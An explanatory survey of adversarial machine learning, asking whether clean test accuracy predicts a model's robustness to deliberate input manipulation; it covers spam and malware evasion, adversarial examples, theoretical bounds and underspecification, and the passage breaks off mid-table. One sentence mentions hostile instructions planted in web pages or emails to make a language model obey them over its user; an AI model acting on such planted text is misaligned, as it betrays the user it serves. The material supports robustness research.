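# Clean test accuracy as a guide to reliability under input manipulation

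## What clean test accuracy measures and what manipulation changes

Clean test accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a machine-learning model classifies or answers correctly. Developers quote it for models that sort photographs, score loan applications or answer exam questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes tests of this kind as the dominant way of evaluating models, and notes that a new algorithm is judged largely by whether it beats the best previous score. People who deploy a model usually also want to know how it will behave when a fraudster, a spammer or the author of a hostile web page deliberately alters its inputs. Whether high clean test accuracy can predict that behavior depends on which inputs the accuracy is averaged over.

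Developers first split their labelled data into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they hold back. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) explains that a model may have memorised its training data, so its score on those inputs would overstate how well it predicts new ones. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions on the test set divided by the number of test inputs, n.

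Test accuracy describes only the n inputs in the test set unless we assume that all inputs, including those the model will receive in use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that they all come from the same probability distribution and none depends on the others. If the assumption holds, test accuracy estimates the probability that the model will get the next input right.

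Clean test accuracy is estimated from a sample, so it has sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for an accuracy a measured on n inputs is roughly a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). A score of 95% on 10,000 inputs is therefore uncertain by about 0.43 percentage points either way. On the 164 questions in HumanEval, a Python coding test, the same score would be uncertain by more than 3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the formula to language models by treating the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, unlimited pool. He also shows that the formula fails when answers are not independent, as in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this dependence raised the standard error for one set of DROP results from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

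The interval estimates how far the score might move by chance if another 10,000 inputs were drawn from the same distribution. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose the 95% model always gives the same answer to the same input. If an attacker finds one input it gets wrong and submits it a thousand times, the model will fail a thousand times, even though its measured accuracy was correct. A larger test set would narrow the interval but would not prevent this. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes the general point that methods for data that drift over time do not cover this case, because they do not let the change depend on the classifier itself.

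A model's accuracy can change even when no one manipulates its inputs. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that the ranking of image models mostly carries over from one dataset to another, but their accuracies do not, even between similar datasets.

### From an input to a decision

A classifier with k possible classes first computes k raw scores, called logits. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The probability for class i is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit for that class. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit.

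Suppose an image classifier produces logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "fox" and 0 for "truck". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 88%, 12% and a little under 1%, so the classifier chooses "cat". Its confidence is the largest probability, 88%, and its logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, 2. The two measures are related but not interchangeable. If 99 rival classes all had a logit of 3, the margin would still be 2, but the confidence would be only 7%. Softmax also doesn't guarantee that answers given with 88% confidence are right 88% of the time.

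Accuracy throws all of this away. A correct answer with a margin of 0.1 counts for exactly as much as one with a margin of 10. For an attacker the difference may matter a good deal, since the attack consists of pushing some rival class above the true one. (A large margin is still not a distance. How much of the input has to change depends on how quickly the logits respond to it.)

Two-class detectors often compare a single score with a cut-off. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that labelled a file legitimate if its score fell below zero and malicious otherwise. They point out that if an attacker stops just past the cut-off, the defender can easily thwart the attack by shifting the cut-off slightly. The attacker does better to keep going until the classifier gives the wrong answer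 with high confidence.

### What an attacker may change

Input manipulation covers any deliberate change to what a model receives. With images, researchers have mostly studied small bounded changes spread over the pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard definition of the resulting adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation and makes the model give the wrong output. Other edits are obvious, such as a strip of tape on a road sign. An applicant can leave a field in a customer record blank or fill it with nonsense. Writers can reword or disguise text, and Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* gives the example of spammers who wrote "vi@gra". Someone can also add instructions to a web page or an email, perhaps leaving the original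 content intact, in the hope that a language model reading it will follow them instead of its user.

Sensor noise, blur and fog can damage an image far more than an attacker would, but unlike an attack, they aren't chosen to make the model fail. Like clean test accuracy, accuracy on blurred photographs is an average over a distribution, though a different one.

A test needs a threat model, which specifies the kind of attacker it assumes. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) defines the threat model by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Knowledge ranges from everything, including the trained model's internal parameters, to only the system's replies to test queries. Between these extremes, an attacker may collect similar data, train a substitute model and practise on that. Capability covers what the attacker can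 alter without defeating their own purpose. For example, malware still has to run after it is edited, and it is easy to add objects to a PDF file but hard to remove them without breaking the file.

An attacker's capability usually includes a perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. When the budget is a distance, researchers write it as ε and can measure it in several ways. For example, an attacker might change the brightness of three pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by +0.3, 0 and −0.4.

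- The L0 measure counts the changed pixels: 2.
- The L2 measure is ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ measure is the largest single change, 0.4.

If the attacker instead brightens all three pixels by 0.3, the L0 measure rises to 3 and the L2 measure to about 0.52, but the L∞ measure falls to 0.3. An L∞ budget of 0.35 would allow the second attack and forbid the first, while an L0 budget of 2 would do the reverse. A claim that a model withstands "small" changes therefore means little without a named measure. Distance is also only a proxy for what matters, which is that the right answer has stayed the same. It is a fair proxy for faint changes to a photograph but a poor one for a planted sentence, because a single added "not" can reverse the meaning of a text.

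### Robust accuracy

Once a threat model and a budget are fixed, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right under every permitted change. It is calculated as (1/n) Σᵢ min 1[h(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], where h is the model, yᵢ is the right answer for input xᵢ, the bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and the minimum runs over every perturbation δ within the budget. Like clean accuracy, this is an average over inputs, but each input is scored on its worst case, so a single change that makes the model wrong counts as a failure.

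When the attacker's budget is zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. At any budget, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged. A model that is right on 95% of clean inputs could therefore have a robust accuracy anywhere from zero to 95%, and the definitions don't make any value in that range more likely than another.

Testers cannot in practice try every perturbation, so they run the strongest attack they have and count the inputs the system still classifies correctly. If the attack is weak, that count is too high. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 test by Šrndić and Laskov of a detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive attack they could conceive succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinear design. But their attack was suited to linear detectors. Nonlinear detectors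 also failed once researchers attacked them by following the gradient of the score (the direction in which it changes fastest). The sampling formula given earlier would have put a narrow interval around the first result without revealing that a better-suited attack could succeed. This is one reason Biggio and Roli want accuracy plotted against attack strength, with equally severe attacks for every system.

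### Spam filters, then neural networks

Biggio and Roli date the start of this field to work on spam filtering in 2004. Many papers date it to 2014 and the work on deep networks, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues attacked a naive Bayes spam filter. The filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. On 2,893 messages sent to a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam, it missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, for an accuracy of 96.7%. When a simulated spammer who knew all the weights could add up to twenty words to each message, starting with the most innocent-looking, the filter missed all 481 spam messages. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408.

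Overall accuracy under the first attack fell only to 83%, because the attack left legitimate mail unchanged. A filter that blocks nothing would have scored the same, so even accuracy measured during an attack can be misleadingly high if it includes inputs that no attacker cares about. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter to counter this specific attack, and it missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. Lowd and Meek objected that the setup was unrealistic because it gives the attacker complete knowledge of the old filter but no knowledge of how it was adjusted.

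Their own experiments, on mail from Hotmail users, compared a naive Bayes filter with a maximum-entropy filter, which also sums word weights but learns them differently. With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages. Which filter was more robust, however, depended on the threat model. An attacker who could send 60,000 to 70,000 test messages needed to add only 9 words to get half of the blocked spam past the maximum-entropy filter, against 29 for naive Bayes, because the maximum-entropy filter had put much larger weights on a few words that such an attacker could find. An attacker with no access to the filter needed 149 words for the maximum-entropy filter and 112 for naive Bayes.

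In 2013 two groups developed gradient-based attacks with different aims. Biggio and colleagues wanted to evade malware detectors. Their attacker could only add keywords to a malicious PDF file, and 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear detector that had correctly classified almost every unaltered file. An attacker who had to develop the attack on a substitute model trained on 100 files did only slightly worse.

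In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were trying to understand what image networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image, by the L2 measure, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected visible alterations to the object or its background. AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich".

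In the same paper, a small network trained on handwritten digits had a clean test accuracy of 98.36%. Manipulating its training images by an average of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on them to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly, so the direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size.

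Szegedy and colleagues also reported figures for three linear classifiers. The one with 7.4% test error was fooled by an average change of 0.062 per pixel, while fooling the one with 20% error took an average change of 0.14. Three simple models on one dataset cannot establish a trend, but they show that a more accurate model is not always harder to fool.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that several kinds of model were highly confident in their wrong answers to manipulated inputs. A user who checked the probability beside such an answer would have had no warning of the error.

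## Why an accurate model can be easy to fool

A model can make very few mistakes on ordinary inputs even though almost every one of those inputs is close to one it would get wrong. Accuracy depends on how much of the input distribution the mistakes take up, and robustness on how far a typical input is from the nearest mistake. In two or three dimensions a small patch of errors can be near only a few points, but with thousands of pixels a small set of errors can be near almost all inputs. For *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It classified 93.81% of clean test images correctly, but none of them once an attacker could shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range.

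### Adding up weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents an artificial task simple enough to work through by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is very weakly correlated with the label.

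With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is wrong only when the average falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, toward the wrong sign. Its accuracy is Φ(3) = 99.87%, compared with 95% for the first feature alone, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

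An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.06, an L∞ budget of 2η, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This shift is about a sixteenth of the feature's standard deviation. The average of the weak features then has mean −0.03y and the same standard deviation as before, so the classifier's accuracy falls to Φ(−3) = 0.13%. The attack succeeds for the same reason the classifier did, which is that small effects add up across 10,000 features. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so the attack can't change its sign, and a classifier that used only that feature would score 95% with or without the attack.

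Tsipras and colleagues proved that no combination of the features gives both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most pδ/(1 − p).

The proof rests on the fact that the shifted weak features have exactly the distribution they would have had under the opposite label. Suppose the first feature points to +1 and the weak features look like −1. This could be a clean input with label −1 and an unlucky first feature, or an attacked input with label +1, and the classifier has no means of telling which. Let s be how often, in such conflicts, it answers with the first feature's label. Let a be how often it answers against both kinds of feature when they agree. Then:

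- On clean inputs the weak features come from the right distribution, so the error rate is p·a + (1 − p)·s.
- Under attack they come from the wrong one, so the accuracy is p·s + (1 − p)·a.

Multiplying the clean error rate by p/(1 − p) gives p·s + p²a/(1 − p). The clean error rate is at most δ, so this expression is at most pδ/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the expression is also at least the accuracy under attack. The accuracy under attack is therefore at most pδ/(1 − p), which proves the bound.

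With p = 0.95, the first feature conflicts with the weak features in 5% of clean inputs and 95% of attacked ones. Each point of clean accuracy that a classifier gains by following the weak features in a conflict therefore lowers its accuracy under attack by 19 points. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

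More training data would not help, since the bound is a property of the distribution. The bound applies only when the sturdy feature is sometimes wrong and any accuracy above its 95% comes from features that the attacker can reverse within the budget. With a budget of 0.02 instead of 0.06, the averaging classifier would still be right 84% of the time under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can produce a classifier that is accurate but easy to fool. When the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, has more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which fits the model to worst-case versions of the inputs, gives standard and robust accuracy of p. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers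 to tell handwritten fives from sevens. As they included pixels more weakly correlated with the label, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

### Rare errors near every point

A model can be fragile even when the classes don't overlap and a reliable feature separates them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used such a task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to decide which sphere it is on. Measuring the point's distance from the centre separates the two classes perfectly.

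"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million new points. The researchers then searched for errors by moving along the surface of a sphere, so that every point they found still belonged to its class. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error they could find was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

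The geometry of high-dimensional spheres accounts for this. Consider a cap, the part of a sphere above some height. On a three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at height 0.98 and is far from most other points. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√500 = 0.045, so nearly all the surface lies close to the equator. A cap with 1% of the surface then begins at height 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10, and the average point is only about 0.10 away from it.

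By a known theorem of geometry, a cap is on average farther from other points than any other error region of the same size. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a model of any architecture with error rate μ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions. For an error rate of one in ten million and n = 500, that bound is 0.23, not much more than the average distance of 0.18 they measured. Doubling the bound for a 1% error rate would require cutting the error rate to about two in a million.

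The bound assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the sphere and that the error rate is not exactly zero. Gilmer and colleagues achieved an error rate of exactly zero by giving unlimited training data to a simpler network whose form suits spheres, and this network had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on a million points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but well over half of its 500 effective coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. The wrong coefficients cancelled out for a typical point.

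On the spheres, the only way to become more robust is to make fewer errors, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' task, raising accuracy above 95% reduces robustness. The results are consistent because they concern different distributions. But someone who knows only that a model has 99% clean accuracy cannot even tell from theory whether a more accurate model would be easier or harder to fool.

Real data restrict errors less than spheres do. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Errors are therefore closer than the digits' geometry requires at that error rate, because of something about the trained network.

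### From errors in noise to a nearby error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a quantity that predicts the distance better than clean accuracy does. They started from a model whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose a clean image lies at distance D from the boundary and the model mislabels everything beyond it. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ). Solving for the distance gives

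D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If the model errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away. That distance does not depend on the number of input values, n, but a typical noise vector has length σ√n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length is 38.8. Random noise of that length causes an error once in a hundred tries, while an attacker who knows the right direction needs a step about 170 times shorter. With only three values, the noise would have length 0.17 and the attacker would have no such advantage. This also helps explain why heavy random noise fooled the digit network of Szegedy and colleagues less often than a faint directed change did.

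The formula does not include clean accuracy. Two models could score the same on clean photographs but have very different error rates in noise, and the formula would then give different distances to their nearest errors.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how inaccurate the formula is for them. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found the noise level at which each test image produced 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient search could find. Most images fell close to the predicted line, but the formula was less accurate for individual cases. For one photograph of a panda, it predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 and the search found one at 0.189, but an error of another class was only 0.024 away. One adversarially trained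 MNIST network did not fit this pattern, since it resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

They also gave a version that doesn't assume a flat boundary. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half in the noise, the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound applies only to noisy copies, so the clean image could in principle be farther from the nearest error than its noisy copies are.

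### Whether photographs fit the geometry

Later theorems extended the geometric argument to classifiers that make no errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) examined the assumptions behind such theorems in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. One such theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, treats images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. It assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a given class and that the density of that class never exceeds some number U. An image from that class then has a probability of at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of being either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of an image that the classifier labels differently.

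The theorem's result depends on U. If a class were spread over much of the cube, U would be small and nearly every image would be vulnerable. If the class occupies a tiny part of the cube, U is so large that the lower bound drops below zero and the theorem gives no information. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and found that real classes are of the second kind, with the space a class takes up shrinking exponentially as resolution rises. Although the theorem's assumption fails, its conclusion held in their experiments, where attacks on varied architectures became easier as resolution increased. They leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks cause this.

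Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute the problem to the networks. They estimated the number of dimensions in the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. For a network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the set for each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of the class had about 10 by the same measure. A set with that many dimensions nearly fills the space, so every image, whatever its class, is close to it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set gained dimensions, compared with a squared distance of about 512 between two random points. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had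 higher robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues had predicted.

It is less clear that the high dimension of these sets explains the vulnerability. Each set was sampled by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network became confident. If a small adjustment is enough from any starting point, the samples will keep nearly all the dimensions of the noise. Their high dimension is then partly a restatement of the fact that small changes are enough to make the network confident.

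### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that trained networks are easy to fool in large part because of real information they have learned about the classes. For inputs x with labels y of +1 or −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it is correlated with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Each weak feature in the task of Tsipras and colleagues is non-robust, because its correlation with the label is about 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it.

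To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on images that almost all looked mislabelled to a person. They made each one the same way. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They then tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

The new network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 when the target classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would label every real dog in the test "cat". A network trained on this version still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for normal training. The faint alterations must therefore have carried patterns that also occur in unaltered pictures and help to classify them. Training only for accuracy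 does not favor visible features, such as an ear or a tail, over these patterns.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The second figure is ten points lower than the original but still far above chance. They had less success with a companion experiment. Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust model. In the replication, such a model had 42.2% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training achieved 61.6%.

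They also pointed out that some attacks don't use predictive features. An attack might exploit a flaw that arose by chance in one network's training and that the same architecture would not have if trained from another random start. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs. To count them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network and measured how far each successful attack moved the copies' average output. The last column below gives the share of attacks that moved this average less than a tenth as far as swapping in a clean image of the target class typically would.

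| L∞ budget | Robust accuracy of the attacked network | Successful attacks that hardly moved the other copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest attacks are therefore mostly bugs, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. Two further checks support this distinction. When Crawford and colleagues built a mislabelled training set from attacks designed not to affect the other copies, networks trained on it scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label for 85.7% of such attacks, compared with 4.5% of ordinary ones.

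Bugs do not explain the disappointing 2.0%, however, because most successful attacks on that model at 8/255 also affected the other copies. Crawford and colleagues infer that the model had still learned non-robust features, because the rebuilt images still contained them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had suggested how this might happen. A non-robust feature may respond to a small but informative part of something visible, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a dataset cannot include the cat without also including the whiskers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had interpreted a similar shortfall as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a model robust, but Crawford and colleagues reject that interpretation.

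A substantial part of the original claim still holds, though it is narrower than the paper's title. Some of a standard network's clean accuracy comes from patterns that an attacker can reverse without a person noticing. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes.

### The objection that classes are well separated

Yang and colleagues argue that accurate models don't have to be easy to fool. They measured the L∞ distance between each training image and the nearest image of a different class. On CIFAR-10 the smallest such distance was 0.212, while standard tests let attackers change each pixel value by up to 0.031. On MNIST the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. On a set of photographed house numbers, the figures were 0.094 and 0.031 after the team removed three faulty examples.

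They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are separated. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a member of one class by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer does not change. Such a classifier is 100% accurate and 100% robust at any budget below r. For CIFAR-10, where the separation is 0.212, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

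One objection to the result from Tsipras and colleagues is that their artificial task differs from classifying photographs. The task's weak features follow normal distributions, which extend to infinity and overlap, so the two classes are not separated. The bound also requires an attack budget of at least 2η, which is enough to move the centre of one class's weak features onto the other's. In contrast, attacks on photographs are much smaller than the gaps between classes.

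The proof covers every possible image of a cat or a dog, but the measurements cover only 50,000 images, and samples in many dimensions look separated even when their classes overlap. This happens in the artificial task. Two random points with 10,000 normally distributed features almost always differ widely in at least one feature, which makes their L∞ distance large. In a sample of 50,000 points from that task, the closest pair with opposite labels would be more than 4 apart, some seventy times the attacker's budget of 0.06. The sample would pass the test that CIFAR-10 passed, even though Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for the task can be both accurate and robust.

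Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. People's ability to recognise the altered pictures is better evidence that a good classifier exists for photographs. This evidence is not quite conclusive, though. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because they cannot use the fragile patterns.

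### A robust classifier that training does not find

Even if the objection is right, it is about which classifiers exist, and a developer has only the one that training produced. High accuracy need not make a model fragile, but ordinary training does little to avoid an accurate, fragile model even when a better one is available. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task that has many perfectly accurate classifiers, one of which is also perfectly robust, but any standard training objective leads to a fragile one.

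Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions for small, simple neural networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, in two-layer networks, an idealised form of gradient descent is biased towards solutions that small input changes can overturn, even when robust solutions exist. The proof covers the training images, on which robustness ought to be easier to achieve than on new ones. *Feature Averaging* (2024) identifies a mechanism much like the averaging classifier above, in which gradient descent tends to combine many useful, fairly robust features into a single fragile one. Neither paper shows that large networks fail for the same reason.

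Training explicitly for robustness helps, but poor generalisation limits the gain. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 43.5% of test images. So networks of this kind can represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on the images they have seen, but they fail to extend it to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the difficulty, and stresses how much depends on the amount of training data.

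## Whether more accurate image models are more robust

Training the same network twice, on the same data and with the same settings, produces two different models because training starts from random weights. Their test accuracies are usually almost equal, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such models often aren't interchangeable. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. A developer can't tell those models apart by their test accuracy.

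One of their examples comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. This difference can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, the growth rate is 0.25 per day if β is 0.5 and D is 4, and also if β is 0.35 and D is 10. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 15% of the population will have the disease in the first case and about 36% in the second.

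### Copies that differ only by chance

To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of a network, changing only the random seed or a similarly arbitrary detail, and confirmed that the copies had nearly the same test accuracy. They then ran stress tests, which measure behavior that matters in use but the ordinary test does not cover.

For ImageNet they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. The stress tests used heavily corrupted versions of the test images, as well as ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

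| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied about twenty times as much in accuracy on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the middle 95% of copies range from about 15% to 24%. Test accuracy did not help predict which copies would do well on corrupted images, since its correlation with accuracy on each kind of corruption was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The differences in test accuracy were about what chance would produce if all the copies were equally good. The differences on ObjectNet were too large for that,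 so some copies were better than others in a way that did not show up in test accuracy.

D'Amour and colleagues' medical example is more worrying. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random weights from which the last stage of training began. The researchers tested them on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, varied more between copies on these photographs than on the 3,712 in the standard test set. Scores vary more on smaller test sets, but the difference was larger than this would explain (one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers also checked how well two copies' predicted probabilities of disease matched how often disease was present. The two copies' results were similar for the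 four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. A clinic could discover this difference only by testing the copies on photographs from its own camera.

*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) argues that this problem has grown as models have improved, because the gains in accuracy came from ever larger networks with more ways to fit the same data. One might have hoped for the reverse, since a model that imitates nature more accurately has less room to work differently from nature. Averaging the copies' predictions often helps, but where the copies vary a lot, the average can do worse on a stress test than the best single copy.

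### The same accuracy under attack

The gap in robustness between two models with the same clean accuracy can be much larger when an attacker tailors the change to a particular model than under the pixelation, which was not tailored to any particular copy of ResNet-50. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for models trained to resist attack, ranks them by robust accuracy, meaning their accuracy under a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the clean and robust accuracies of 17 of the leaderboard's ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, or about 1.6% of its range. One model had a clean accuracy of 75.3% and a robust accuracy of 38.8%, while another had 75.0% and 53.6%.

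Clean accuracy differs by three images in a thousand, far too few to be meaningful. Accuracy under attack differs by 148 images, several times what sampling error would produce. Ordinary models do much worse than either, as Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did. In *CÆNL*, Alqithami (2026) added a term to the training objective that encourages a network to group images of the same class tightly together. This improved clean accuracy, but accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 was close to zero.

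Among the 17 listed models, however, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to have higher robust accuracy. The rank correlation was about 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Reznik and colleagues note that the larger models tended to do better on both measures. But they took these models from the top of a robustness leaderboard, so all 17 had already been trained to resist this kind of attack.

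### Thousands of architectures

A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and the connections between them. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked every distinct architecture in a standard collection. Each architecture repeats a block with six connections, and each connection can be any of five operations, which gives 15,625 combinations, 6,466 of them distinct. All the networks had ordinary training with the same recipe.

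Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, then adversarially trained the same 6,466 architectures on three datasets. Because the architectures are the same, comparing the two studies shows how much the training method matters. The table gives the rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. FGSM is a quick attack that takes a single step along the gradient, while PGD takes many smaller steps and is much stronger.

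| Training | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
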